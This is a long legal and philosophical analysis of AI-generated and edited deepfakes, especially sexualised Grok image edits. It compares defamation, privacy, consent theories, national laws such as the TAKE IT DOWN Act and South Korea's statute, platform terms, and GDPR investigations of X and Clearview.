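These cases concern errors that nobody requested. When a user orders a fake photograph, the software does what he asked, and his fault is easy to prove if the victim can find him. The OECD's *Graham Norton Wins US Court Order Against Meta Over Harmful AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Irish broadcaster Graham Norton needed a court order to learn who ran a Facebook page of fake images and stories about him. Griffin Law's *Deepfakes and defamation* describes a British claim over a deepfake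 video that a Mr Yakoob used against the Labour party in a local election. He reportedly paid the claimant, Ms Bennett, a substantial sum, but nobody identified the video's maker.

In December 2025, a federal jury in Florida found the blogger Milagro Cooper liable to the rapper Megan Thee Stallion for defamation, for inflicting emotional distress and for promoting an altered sexual image, according to Law360's *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake* (2025). TheGrio's *‘I’m just happy’* (2025) reports that the jury awarded $75,000 and the judge cut it to $59,000. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the judge wrote that the verdict supported judgment on the distress and altered-image claims, without naming defamation. Cooper had encouraged her followers to watch a deepfake that somebody else had made. The altered-image claim fell under a law written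 for sexual fakes, and the rapper could win it without showing that anyone believed the deepfake was real.

### The five test cases

The fake endorsement suits defamation best. The advertisement identifies the well-known person and makes a false statement of fact to the public, namely that he recommends the investment. The advertiser knows this is untrue, so the actual malice rule would not bar the claim. Harm to reputation is harder to show, because recommending an investment is not disgraceful. The claimant would have to argue that viewers now think he promotes scams, or that people who lost money blame him. If the product were respectable, he might have no defamation claim, though false light could cover the case if a court found the falsehood highly offensive. Either way, the people who lost their savings would have to rely on the law of fraud.

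A defamation claim over the bikini reply fails because the request is visible in the thread, so a reasonable reader would conclude only that a stranger asked for a picture and got it. The image may be degrading, but defamation requires a false statement of fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a class action against xAI alleges that Grok's images "gave the false impression" that the women in them were really shown that way. That allegation is more plausible when a picture circulates outside its original thread.

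A defamation claim over the private nude fails earlier, because the man shows the image to nobody. His colleague might argue that the app's operator published it by sending it to the man. But the man ordered the fake, so he is even less likely than Riehl to mistake the output for fact.

The labelled satire's caption stays on screen throughout, which makes it a far better antidote than the article in *Charleston*. The politician would also face the US Supreme Court's protection of parody in *Hustler v. Falwell*. The sunny sky in the friend's edit is trivially false, but it doesn't make anyone think less of the friend.

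Defamation thus treats the friend's edit as most people would, without inventing consent, and gives satirists a clear rule. But it fails to cover either of the sexual cases, which most people would condemn. Companies could also avoid liability easily. If X stamped every Grok image with a permanent label, almost no viewer could claim to have been deceived, but the women in the pictures would be just as exposed.

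### Whether defamation law could adapt

Courts have sometimes defined defamation broadly enough to cover ridicule. In *Burton v. Crowell Publishing* (1936), a cigarette advertisement showed an amateur jockey carrying his saddle, and the camera angle made a hanging strap look like a grotesque part of his body. Judge Learned Hand accepted that no reader would take the picture literally, but held that the jockey could sue because it exposed him to ridicule. In *Berkoff v Burchill* (1996), the English Court of Appeal held that calling an actor hideously ugly could be defamatory for much the same reason.

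A court that revived this idea could apply it to the bikini reply, since the point of the request was to expose the woman to ridicule. But American judges have since moved away from it. Although Kiesau was a private person in a private dispute, the Iowa justices still applied the test from *Falwell*, which requires a picture that people could take as fact. If ridicule were enough, politicians could also sue over cruel cartoons. Defamation law appeals to defenders of free speech mainly because it punishes only lies, and it would lose that appeal.

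Technology may narrow the law further. Tedone expects people to believe chatbots more as they improve, but people may come to believe photographs less, because more convincing fakes give ordinary viewers more reason to doubt any startling picture. Defendants could then argue that no reasonable person believes an unverified nude, even one without a label.

Keren-Paz would rather treat intimate fakes as a breach of privacy. He argues that if someone's naked body is a private matter, every depiction of it is private, including an inaccurate one. This would answer the objection that an invented body reveals no information about the person depicted. He extends the argument, more tentatively, to images that viewers know are fake, partly because studies suggest that labelling an image as fake does not remove the harm. He also notes that in English law, privacy claimants can get interim injunctions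 more easily than defamation claimants and have longer to sue.

His other objection is that a victim who sues for defamation must argue that the picture would lower her in the eyes of right-thinking people. Her lawyer then has to claim that decent people think less of a woman who appears naked. A judge who agrees gives that prejudice official approval, and a judge who disagrees may reject her claim for that reason.

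## Laws that treat the wrong as sexual abuse

Defamation and likeness claims do not depend on whether an image is sexual. Many feminist lawyers and philosophers therefore think that both miss the main harm of a sexual fake. They class such fakes as sexual abuse, alongside upskirting, voyeurism and threats to publish nude photographs. Legislators in several countries now agree, and some of these countries punish people just for making the images.

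### The case for a sexual wrong

In April 2018 the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub was campaigning for justice over the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl. Someone put Ayyub's face on a woman's body in a pornographic video, and people shared it tens of thousands of times, according to *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024). Strangers messaged her to ask her rates for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. One person who spread the video told her "this is what happens when you write lies about Modi" (Citron, 2019, *Sexual Privacy*). Ayyub later said that she censored herself out of necessity.

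People who disliked Ayyub's journalism probably chose pornography to attack her because sexual humiliation is especially effective against women. Neither a likeness right nor defamation law accounts for that choice. Citron cites a Microsoft study in which nearly 80% of employers used search results to judge candidates, and the results counted against the candidate about 70% of the time. She argues that women, sexual minorities and Black people suffer most from this because employers hold sexual stereotypes about them.

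Most victims are women, which supports her argument. George cites a 2023 survey in which 98% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those showed women. The survey predates editors like Grok's, whose targets included a smaller share of women, though still a large majority. Victims often leave social media or stop speaking publicly, which Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, call a "gendered chilling effect". If enough women do so, women as a group have less say in public life, including those who were never targeted.

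The argument from subordination gives the state a good reason to intervene, but it does not fully explain the wrong to each victim. A man whose classmates put his face into a pornographic video has a serious complaint even though men as a group are rarely targets. A theory of sexual abuse therefore also has to explain what the maker does to the person depicted.

### What the maker does to the person in the picture

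Citron argues that the maker of a sexual deepfake invades the victim's sexual privacy, which she defines as the social norms that govern access to, and information about, people's intimate lives. She ranks it above other kinds of privacy because people need it for sexual autonomy, close relationships and equality. She accepts that a deepfake does not show the victim's real body, but says that such videos "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities" by displaying a sexuality that the victim did not choose. She later adopted the broader term "intimate privacy", which, as she explained in *Citron Foundation talk*, also covers people's thoughts, health, online searches and closest relationships. She wants the law to protect it as a civil right, according to CyberScoop's *Danielle Keats Citron makes the case for the ‘right to intimate privacy’*.

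Some feminist scholars told Citron that punishing people who post nude pictures would confirm the idea that women should be ashamed of their bodies. She replied that the law would protect each person's decision about who sees her body, regardless of how anyone feels about nudity. Her approach also avoids Keren-Paz's objection to defamation law, because the victim doesn't have to argue that the picture disgraces her.

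The philosopher Claire Benn rejects the appeal to privacy. As Benn argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, someone who starts from a public photograph and invents the rest has not intruded on anything private, so the violation of privacy is only simulated. She bases the wrong on consent instead, in three steps:

1. Agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be filmed. Guests whom a hidden camera records in a rented flat have a complaint about the recording, although they consented to everything it shows. Making a sexual image therefore requires its own consent.
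2. The requirement applies to any image that is "of us". An image can be of someone because others recognise her in it, or because it derives from a photograph that recorded light from her body. Retouching does not remove the requirement, since photographers have always retouched and a filter on a nude photograph plainly leaves the need for consent intact.
3. Someone who turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual one has made a sexual image of her, so he needs her consent too.

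Benn's argument applies as soon as someone makes the image, whether or not viewers believe it, and doesn't depend on evidence that pornography causes harm. Its weak point is the idea that an image can be of someone because it is physically connected to them. An image model learns from millions of photographs, and Benn admits that if the connection never breaks, everyone in the training data could object whenever the model generates pornography. She leaves open where the connection ends. In the test cases, recognition is enough because the user picks a particular person.

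Unlike Citron and Benn, De Ruiter (2021) does not treat sexual images as a special category in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. She considers deepfakes "morally suspect" but not wrong in themselves, since the same technology can restore a voice to someone who has lost it through illness. In her view, whether a particular deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The first matters most because people's faces and voices are so closely tied to who they are. She quotes a victim of deepfake pornography who wanted to shout "That's not me!" She concludes that everyone has a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to portray them realistically in ways they would object to.

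De Ruiter's test is more lenient than Kirkpatrick's, because it depends on whether the person would object, not on whether she gave permission. The friend in the holiday photograph would presumably not mind the hat, so the test would allow it. But the test covers a fake political speech on the same basis as a fake nude. If de Ruiter is right, a law limited to sexual images covers only the most common violation of a general right, and legislators need a further reason for stopping there.

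One reason to treat the wrong as sexual abuse is what Rini and Cohen (2022) call virtual domination. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* compares users who request particular actresses in particular sex acts to customers ordering pizza toppings. It also identifies a second victim whom the other accounts mostly ignore, the pornographic performer whose body is used in a face-swap and who did not consent either. There is no such performer when an image editor invents the body.

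Their account fits the bikini reply well. A stranger gives an order about a woman's body beneath her own post, and a machine carries it out at once in front of an audience. Nobody is fooled, but Rini and Cohen hold that deepfakes "do not have to trick anyone in order to be harmful". A fake can also harm without deceiving anyone by forcing its target to make a statement she never wanted to make, which they call illocutionary harm. Their example is a legend about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly had an aide spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, just to make the man deny it. This second harm is not specifically sexual, and it hardly affects the woman in the bikini reply, who has nothing to deny.

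George agrees that deepfake pornography is a sexual offence but would still use defamation law against it. She argues that a "fake" label describes only how someone made the video, which is still presented as a view of the woman's sex life. The House of Lords reasoned the opposite way in *Charleston*, and American courts would have to depart from their usual test for parody to accept her argument. The advantage of defamation law is that a victim can sue without waiting for the police. Noelle Martin, an Australian student whose face strangers had put into pornography when she was 18, went to the police, who told her they could do nothing. One website operator offered to delete a video if she sent him nude photographs. Citron reports that Martin then helped officials in New South Wales draft a criminal law.

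### Five laws compared

The laws below differ most on whether someone commits a wrong by making an image without showing it to anybody.

| Law | Conduct covered | Consent | State of mind | Penalty | Is making alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Publishing a sexual fake online, or threatening to | The person did not consent to publication | Knowing publication, and harm that the publisher intended or caused | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child | No |
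| US DEFIANCE bill | Making or possessing a fake in order to disclose it; disclosing or soliciting it | The person did not consent | Knowledge that she did not consent, or reckless disregard of it | Damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | Only with intent to disclose |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, England and Wales, as amended | Making a fake or requesting one; sharing is a separate offence | The person did not consent, and the maker had no reasonable belief that she did | Intentional making, whatever the motive | For making, a fine, a short prison term or both | Yes |
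| South Korea's sexual crimes law, as amended in 2024 | Making or distributing a fake; possessing or watching one | The fake is against the person's will | Intent, but no plan to distribute | Up to seven years or 50 million won; three years or 30 million won for possessing or watching | Yes |
| Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 | Posting an image online, or threatening to | Consent must be express, voluntary and informed | No need to prove intent to harm | Civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units per breach, about A$165,000 at 2025 rates | No |

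The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has applied since President Trump signed it in May 2025. It covers a fake of an adult only if a reasonable person could not distinguish the image from an authentic one. It also excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The requirement that the fake look authentic is a weakness. Ding and Suresh point out that many nudification tools produce pictures that look fake, and that some stamp the word "FAKE" on them. A defendant could argue that viewers can tell such a picture from a real one. Ding and Suresh quote a similar excuse from a deepfake maker, who said that women could "just say, 'It's not me, this has been faked'".

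The DEFIANCE bill would let victims sue over a fake that otherwise looks authentic, even if a label or its context reveals that it is fake. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but the House did not act on it. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. That version went to the House, where it faces the same January deadline as the NO FAKES bill.

Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to accept requests from victims, remove an intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This includes deepfakes, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a Federal Trade Commission notice that a Kansas news site reprinted. The commission, which protects American consumers, enforces the duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. In May,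 it wrote to a dozen websites to urge them to comply. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, it asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

A victim sends a much simpler request than the NO FAKES bill would require. She faces no special penalty for errors in it, and the uploader has no procedure for demanding that the platform restore the picture. This makes removal fast, but it also makes it easier to remove lawful pictures with false complaints, especially as platforms are not liable for mistaken removals in good faith. The removal deadline also starts running only after the victim has found the image and reported it. Ding and Suresh object that removal laws leave this work to victims, many of whom cannot face it, while the tools keep producing new images. Minnesota's ban on the tools themselves is one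 answer, but Masnick reported on Techdirt in July that xAI has sued to block it.

English law now makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. When Keren-Paz wrote in October 2025, only sharing one was an offence. Parliament had already approved the creation offence, and the government brought it into force in February 2026, weeks after the Grok scandal began. Prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe she did. The Sexual Offences Act uses the same test for rape, so Parliament adopted the parallel between sex and sexual images that Benn's argument relies on. Asking for such an image is a separate offence, so a Grok user cannot avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot made it. Someone with a reasonable excuse has a defence.

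South Korea has punished sexual deepfakes since 2020, but at first only if the maker intended to distribute them. In the summer of 2024, Koreans learned of Telegram groups in which members exchanged fakes of classmates, teachers and soldiers. That September, the National Assembly removed the intent requirement, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess or watch these fakes. Making a sexual deepfake can now lead to prison in Korea even if the maker keeps it private, though philosophers dispute whether doing so wrongs anyone.

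Australia's federal regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can take people to court for civil penalties, which spares victims the cost of suing. It sued Anthony Rotondo, who had posted deepfakes of well-known Australian women on a pornographic website. He told the regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs. Under the Online Safety Act, the commissioner had to show that he posted the images without consent, but not that he meant to hurt the women or that anyone believed the images were real. The Act would not have applied if he had only kept the images on his computer.

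### Whether a bikini is intimate

Whether these measures help the woman shown in a bikini depends on how they define an intimate image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE bill rely on an existing federal definition, which covers uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus, a woman's nipples, and sexual acts. An ordinary bikini covers all of these body parts, so under the TAKE IT DOWN Act X has no duty to remove the image within 48 hours, and the stranger who requested it committed no offence. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok users requested nudity less often than more revealing outfits, so the federal law does not cover much of what happened on X.

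The English definition is wider. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts, including parts visible through wet or transparent clothing. It is usually read to cover people in underwear too, but it does not mention swimwear. An ordinary bikini edit is therefore probably lawful, while a request for a transparent bikini, or for a thong that exposes the buttocks, may well be a crime. Australia's definition includes the breasts and the genital area when bare or covered by underwear, but only where a reasonable person would expect privacy. A woman in a bikini on a beach would have difficulty meeting either condition.

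South Korea's law covers any image, video or audio of a person edited into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame, without listing body parts. The country's Supreme Court has broadly interpreted similar wording in the law on secret filming. In December 2020, it overturned the acquittal of a man who had filmed a woman in leggings on a bus. A Korean judge could easily find that the law on edited images covers the bikini reply.

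The Korean wording is closer to Benn's theory. She adopts the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, on which something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. A bikini photograph taken on a beach is not pornography, but Benn thinks it becomes so on a hard-core website. A picture that a stranger requests to sexualise a woman in front of his followers could also meet the definition. This test describes the wrong better than a list of body parts does, but it is risky in criminal law because a user cannot always predict how an audience will treat a picture. I think a broad definition suits removal duties and civil penalties better than prison sentences, because a mistake harms the defendant less.

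### Edits outside the definitions

A user could have a model alter a photograph of a colleague to show her on her knees, fully clothed, eating from a dog's bowl. The picture is meant to degrade her, and she may find it as humiliating as the bikini edit. None of the five laws covers it unless a court finds the pose sexual, though it closely fits Rini and Cohen's account of domination and de Ruiter's right to self-representation. The English and Australian laws also cover images of people using the toilet, which are private but not necessarily sexual. Those two laws are therefore based partly on privacy, but they still exclude a humiliating scene like this one, which shows nothing private.

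A Muslim woman who always covers her hair in public may feel undressed if someone removes her headscarf with an image editor. American, English and Korean law would normally treat the result as an ordinary portrait. Australia's definition covers an image that appears to show a person without clothing of religious or cultural significance that she consistently wears in public, provided the image also appears to show her where she could reasonably expect privacy. That condition makes sense for a photograph that a former husband took at home, but it works badly for an edited street photograph, because the street is still in the picture. To cover such edits, a legislature would have to drop the privacy condition for altered images.

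None of the five laws covers the fake endorsement, and most people would not call it sexual abuse. The philosophers' theories often cover more than the laws do. Benn suggests that using someone's image to advertise a product may also require separate consent, and that her argument could extend to fake political speeches. But her argument is persuasive largely because of the comparison with sex, where nearly everyone accepts that people need specific consent. There is no similar agreement about advertising. Without it, her claim that the well-known person is wronged looks much like an appeal to Kirkpatrick's general right over one's image, and it would need the same exceptions for painters, hairdressers and friends.

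## Does posting a photograph permit others to alter it?

The woman in the bikini reply posted her photograph on a public account, where anyone could look at it, copy it or joke about it. The stranger could argue that she gave up her say over the picture by posting it. Kirkpatrick and Benn would reject this argument, but American privacy law and the terms people accept when they join a platform give it some support.

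### Public pictures in American privacy law

In many US states, people can sue someone who publicises private facts about them. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, excludes facts that are already public and anything a person "leaves open to the public eye". A separate tort covers intrusion into someone's private affairs, but looking at a public post is not an intrusion.

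This leniency makes sense because, if people kept control of everything they published, a journalist would need a politician's permission to report his boasts, and a critic could not reproduce the advertisement she was attacking. This argument supports letting people repeat or discuss what somebody posted, but it is weaker when an altered picture shows something the person never posted.

Two Californian cases about one photograph illustrate the difference. A photographer took a picture of a married couple, the Gills, embracing at a market in Los Angeles. In *Gill v. Hearst Publishing* (1953), the state's Supreme Court held that they could not sue a magazine merely for printing the picture, because they had embraced in public. But a year earlier the same court had let them sue *Ladies' Home Journal*, which had used the picture to illustrate the "wrong" kind of love, based only on sexual attraction.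 Although the Gills had embraced in public, they had done nothing to invite that description of their marriage.

The woman shown in the bikini reply can say much the same about her clothed photograph. The analogy is imperfect because readers might have believed the magazine, while nobody in the thread believes the chatbot's picture is real. Still, *Gill* shows that even a legal system that gives public images little protection does not treat public exposure as permission for every later use.

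### What X's terms allow

X's terms of service give the company much broader rights than tort law does. Users who post grant X a worldwide, royalty-free licence that includes the right to "adapt" and "modify" their content in any media "now known or later developed" and "for any purpose". Since November 2024 the terms have expressly included "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models". A revision that took effect on 15 January 2026 also counts prompts and AI outputs as content, and the terms hold users responsible for their content.

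X's lawyers could argue that the woman had licensed X to modify the photograph. But the licence comes from whoever posts a photograph, who is often not the person in it. A man who posts a picture from an office party accepts the terms only for himself. He also promises X that he has the rights he is granting, which may give X a complaint against him, but his colleagues have not agreed to anything.

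If the woman posted a selfie, she probably owns the copyright and accepted the terms. X must then argue that permission to modify a photograph includes permission to simulate the person. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a similar argument from a media company that relied on its copyright in a voice actor's recordings. American courts have not settled the question for image editors. xAI has invoked its terms against a woman who sued it over Grok's pictures of her.

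### Licences signed before generative AI

Actors, athletes and lecturers have signed broad image licences for decades. Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, cite forms from American universities, including one that Yale gives to speakers. It lets the university edit a recording and use it forever, including in media that do not yet exist, and releases Yale from claims for defamation and invasion of privacy. A deepfake is arguably an edited recording, and courts have generally enforced wording this broad. In *Neal v. Electronic Arts*, a football player could not sue over his appearance in a video game because he had signed a contract that let others license his name, picture and likeness.

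Preminger and Kugler think courts should read clauses that license a performer's likeness differently when the use is a deepfake. A performer who licensed her "likeness" would have understood the word to mean photographs, film, her voice and perhaps an impersonation. Studios were limited by the footage they had. A deepfake can show her in scenes she never acted and compete with her for work, so applying the old wording to it would transfer far more than she thought she was selling.

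Under one proposal, a licence would not cover digital replicas unless it names them. The parties would have to negotiate that permission separately, as actors already do for nude scenes. Permission would normally cover a single use, and even an "unlimited" grant would expire after a period such as the seven years California allows for personal service contracts. Trivial uses would be exempt, so a studio with the right to dub a film could match the actor's lips to the new dialogue.

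Courts could adopt this rule without new legislation, since they already refuse to infer a right to sublicense someone's image from a contract that does not mention one. A narrower Illinois law, passed in 2024, makes a clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work that the person it depicts would otherwise have done in person and does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The Illinois law does not apply if a lawyer or union negotiated the clause for that person.

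One objection is that phrases such as "now known or later developed" exist to cover inventions that nobody can foresee. In 1998 a federal appeals court let Disney sell *Fantasia* on video under a 1939 licence for Stravinsky's music, although home video did not exist in 1939. A defender of the proposal can reply that the videotape carried the same recording in a new format, while a deepfake shows a performance that never took place.

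The foreseeability argument is stronger for people who signed long ago than for people who join X now, after months of publicity about Grok. New users would have to rely on Preminger and Kugler's other reason, that people seldom read standard terms and cannot negotiate them. The proposed definition of a digital replica covers only pictures that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, so it might exclude an obvious fake such as the bikini reply. Article 1021 of China's Civil Code is simpler and has no such limit. Under it, courts resolve doubts about a licence to use someone's portrait in favour of the person portrayed.

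### Purpose limitation and the Clearview cases

Under European data protection law, people keep rights in information about themselves after publishing it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable living person, and Britain has a very similar law. The information need not be true, so an invented body attached to a real face can count as personal data. This avoids the difficulty that such images cause for contextual integrity. The law also regulates altering personal data. The glossary in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) lists "adapting" and "altering" as forms of processing.

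Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility under Article 6(4), it must consider any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and the available safeguards. An analyst applying contextual integrity would ask similar questions, but under these rules a regulator can fine a company that gets the answers wrong. If a woman posted a photograph for her followers, a company would find it hard to present altering it to undress her for a stranger as a compatible purpose.

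The best-known cases about public photographs concern Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of pictures from websites and social networks. It converted the faces into numerical templates and sold police forces a service that finds other pictures of the same person. In 2022 the data regulators of France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator reasoned that people who post photographs may expect others to see them, but do not expect a company to feed the pictures into a facial recognition system. It concluded that the company's commercial interest did not outweigh these people's rights.

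These decisions have been hard to enforce because Clearview has no office in the EU. Britain's regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

In 2025 the Court of King's Bench of Alberta upheld an order against Clearview but accepted part of the company's case. It found the province's consent rule for public internet data too broad, partly because the rule would also cover ordinary search engines. The friend's edit raises the same worry about a consent rule for image editing, so such a rule has to consider the purpose of the use.

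Clearview's conduct also differed from X's, because Clearview built a permanent database of people who had no dealings with it, whereas an image editor handles one picture at a user's request. But the French regulator's distinction between seeing a photograph and exploiting it applies easily to image editing too.

### Data that a person has "manifestly made public"

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sensitive data includes information about someone's health, religion or sex life, and biometric data used to identify a person. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and X might try to use it against the woman in the bikini reply.

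The exception lifts only the special ban, so the organisation still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6 and must still respect the limits on what the data may be used for. The EU's Court of Justice has also read the exception narrowly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it required that the person had deliberately chosen to make the data available to the general public. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held in 2024 that this did not permit Meta to process other data about his sexuality that the company had obtained elsewhere.

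The woman published a clothed photograph, which is not normally sensitive data. The generated picture may be sensitive, but she never published it. The exception therefore does not help X with either image.

It is less certain whether the generated picture is sensitive data, but the Court of Justice's December 2025 judgment in *Russmedia* supports the woman. In that case, an online advertisement used a Romanian woman's photographs and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The court treated the advertisement as containing data about her sex life, even though the claim was false. It held that the website's operator had to check, before publishing such an advertisement, that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. A court could still distinguish the cases, because a bikini picture implies less about a person's sex life than that advertisement did.

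The GDPR also exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". The sender of the friend's edit is probably exempt. The stranger who posts the bikini picture to an unlimited audience probably is not, since the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003). The man who makes the private nude has a much better claim to the exemption. But it does not cover companies that provide the tools for personal activities, so his colleague could still complain about the app's operator. If he runs the model on his own laptop, she may have no remedy under data protection law.

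### The Irish and British investigations of Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU because the company has its European base there. On 17 February, the regulator announced an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for the processing, followed the principles in Article 5, built data protection into the product's design and assessed the risks beforehand. Since April 2025, it has also been investigating whether X could lawfully train Grok on Europeans' public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

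Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) opened formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO is considering how people's data was used to generate intimate images and whether Grok had adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the ICO's route "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" compared with Ofcom's parallel case. One reason may be that the ICO does not have to decide whether each picture was illegal to share.

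The European argument is strong on paper, but by early December 2026 neither regulator had announced a decision in its image investigation. The ICO said in February that it had not reached a view on whether anyone had broken the law.

The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has moved faster on training data. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, it asked X in November to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, and X suspended the practice. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the regulator objects that people who write to a user of an AI agent probably do not know that the agent may process their data. The same objection applies to the colleagues in the office party photograph. But the statement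 concerns private messages, so it does not settle what companies may do with pictures on public accounts.

### What each framework accepts as consent

| Framework | What counts as consent | How specific it must be | Whether the person can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image rights in Germany and China | Agreement to the use, which can be implicit in Germany | Courts look at the purpose; Chinese courts resolve doubts in the person's favour | In Germany, for an important reason; in China, on reasonable notice if the licence has no fixed term |
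| Property right in the NO FAKES bill | A signed written licence | It must describe the intended uses reasonably specifically | Not unless the contract allows it, but the licence lasts at most ten years |
| Contextual integrity | Agreement, where the norms of the setting call for it | The norms decide | An objection can make a previously acceptable flow inappropriate |
| GDPR | A freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication | Separate for each purpose, and explicit for sensitive data | At any time, without making earlier processing unlawful |
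| Defamation | Agreement to publication of the statement | It covers only what the person agreed to | Before publication |
| Sexual abuse laws | Agreement to the particular act | Agreeing to the making of an image is not agreeing to its publication | Before the act |

Posting a photograph publicly does not count as consent to a sexual picture under any of these frameworks. They differ more over harmless edits, such as when a stranger copies a woman's photograph, puts her on the moon and posts the result. German and Chinese image rights would normally require her consent, whereas contextual integrity would permit the edit if people who post publicly generally accept such jokes. Defamation and sexual abuse laws would not cover it.

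Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company can instead rely on its legitimate interests if they outweigh those of the person in the photograph. She can then object, but she may have less control than the GDPR's strict definition of consent suggests. A company that relies on consent risks losing its legal ground, because she can withdraw consent at any time.

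### What people who post photographs expect

Contextual integrity, the GDPR's compatibility test and Preminger and Kugler's argument all depend partly on what people expect, and the evidence on this is thin. Platform terms are a poor guide to those expectations. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98% missed clauses that included a demand for their first-born child. Fiesler and Proferes, in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), found that few Twitter users knew researchers could study their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Users' answers varied with the details of the proposed research, so a single question about "public data" would have been misleading.

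Researchers could study this question with a method that Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin have applied to other privacy questions. They would show people short scenarios and randomly vary who edits the photograph, what changes, who sees the result and whether the person pictured has objected. Respondents would rate how acceptable each edit was and how likely it was to happen. The two ratings must stay separate, because a woman who has read about Grok may expect a stranger to digitally undress her in a photograph and still find it unacceptable. The sample should include people who appear in other people's posts, since they did not choose to publish those pictures.

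If respondents accepted the moon picture from strangers but rejected the bikini picture, a general consent rule would be too strict and a rule based on the kind of edit would fit better. If they rejected both, the German and Chinese approach would look much stronger. Repeating the survey every year would also test Diamantis's fear that a company can change the norms by making its own product seem normal.

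Researchers could check the answers against behaviour by comparing the three countries that blocked Grok in January 2026 with their neighbours. If women in the neighbouring countries deleted photographs or made their accounts private more often than men, and more often than women in the three countries, that would suggest they had not expected such edits when they posted. X holds the data. A European comparison, before and after X restricted the tool, may be easier to carry out because EU law lets approved researchers request platform data to study risks within the Union.

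## Is anyone wronged by a fake that deceives nobody or is never shared?

Researchers have surveyed people about sexual fakes, including two kinds that defamation law doesn't cover. One kind, such as the bikini reply, is known to be fake and deceives nobody. The other, such as the private nude, is never shared. If only damaging lies wronged people, neither the woman on X nor the colleague would have a complaint. Lawyers and philosophers who think they do have one must explain what it is.

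### What a label changes

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. Respondents considered the pornographic videos extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labeling these videos as fictional did not make them seem any less wrong, but it made videos without sexual content seem much less wrong. Respondents also thought much worse of a fake that showed someone doing something discreditable, such as taking illegal drugs, than of one that did not.

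In a follow-up study, people wanted makers of deepfakes to face both civil and criminal liability. In another, participants judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real nude photographs without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

When a fake is not sexual, then, people judge it much as a defamation judge would, by whether viewers will believe something discreditable about the person. They judge pornography by some other standard. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate photographs, which state supreme courts have generally upheld against free-speech challenges. Kugler and Pace would leave other deepfakes mostly to defamation law.

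The finding about labels may mean respondents believe that a sexual fake wrongs the person even if every viewer knows it is fake. Or they may still be worried about deception, because they expect somebody to crop out the label and repost the video. The experiments also leave open how to judge the bikini reply, which is sexual but not pornographic and has no label except the stranger's request.

### Harm without belief

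Keren-Paz, who would treat intimate fakes as a breach of privacy, argues that a fake can damage someone even when nobody believes it. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and others, in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as saying that she did. In a more recent study, participants judged a person more harshly after watching satire than after direct criticism.

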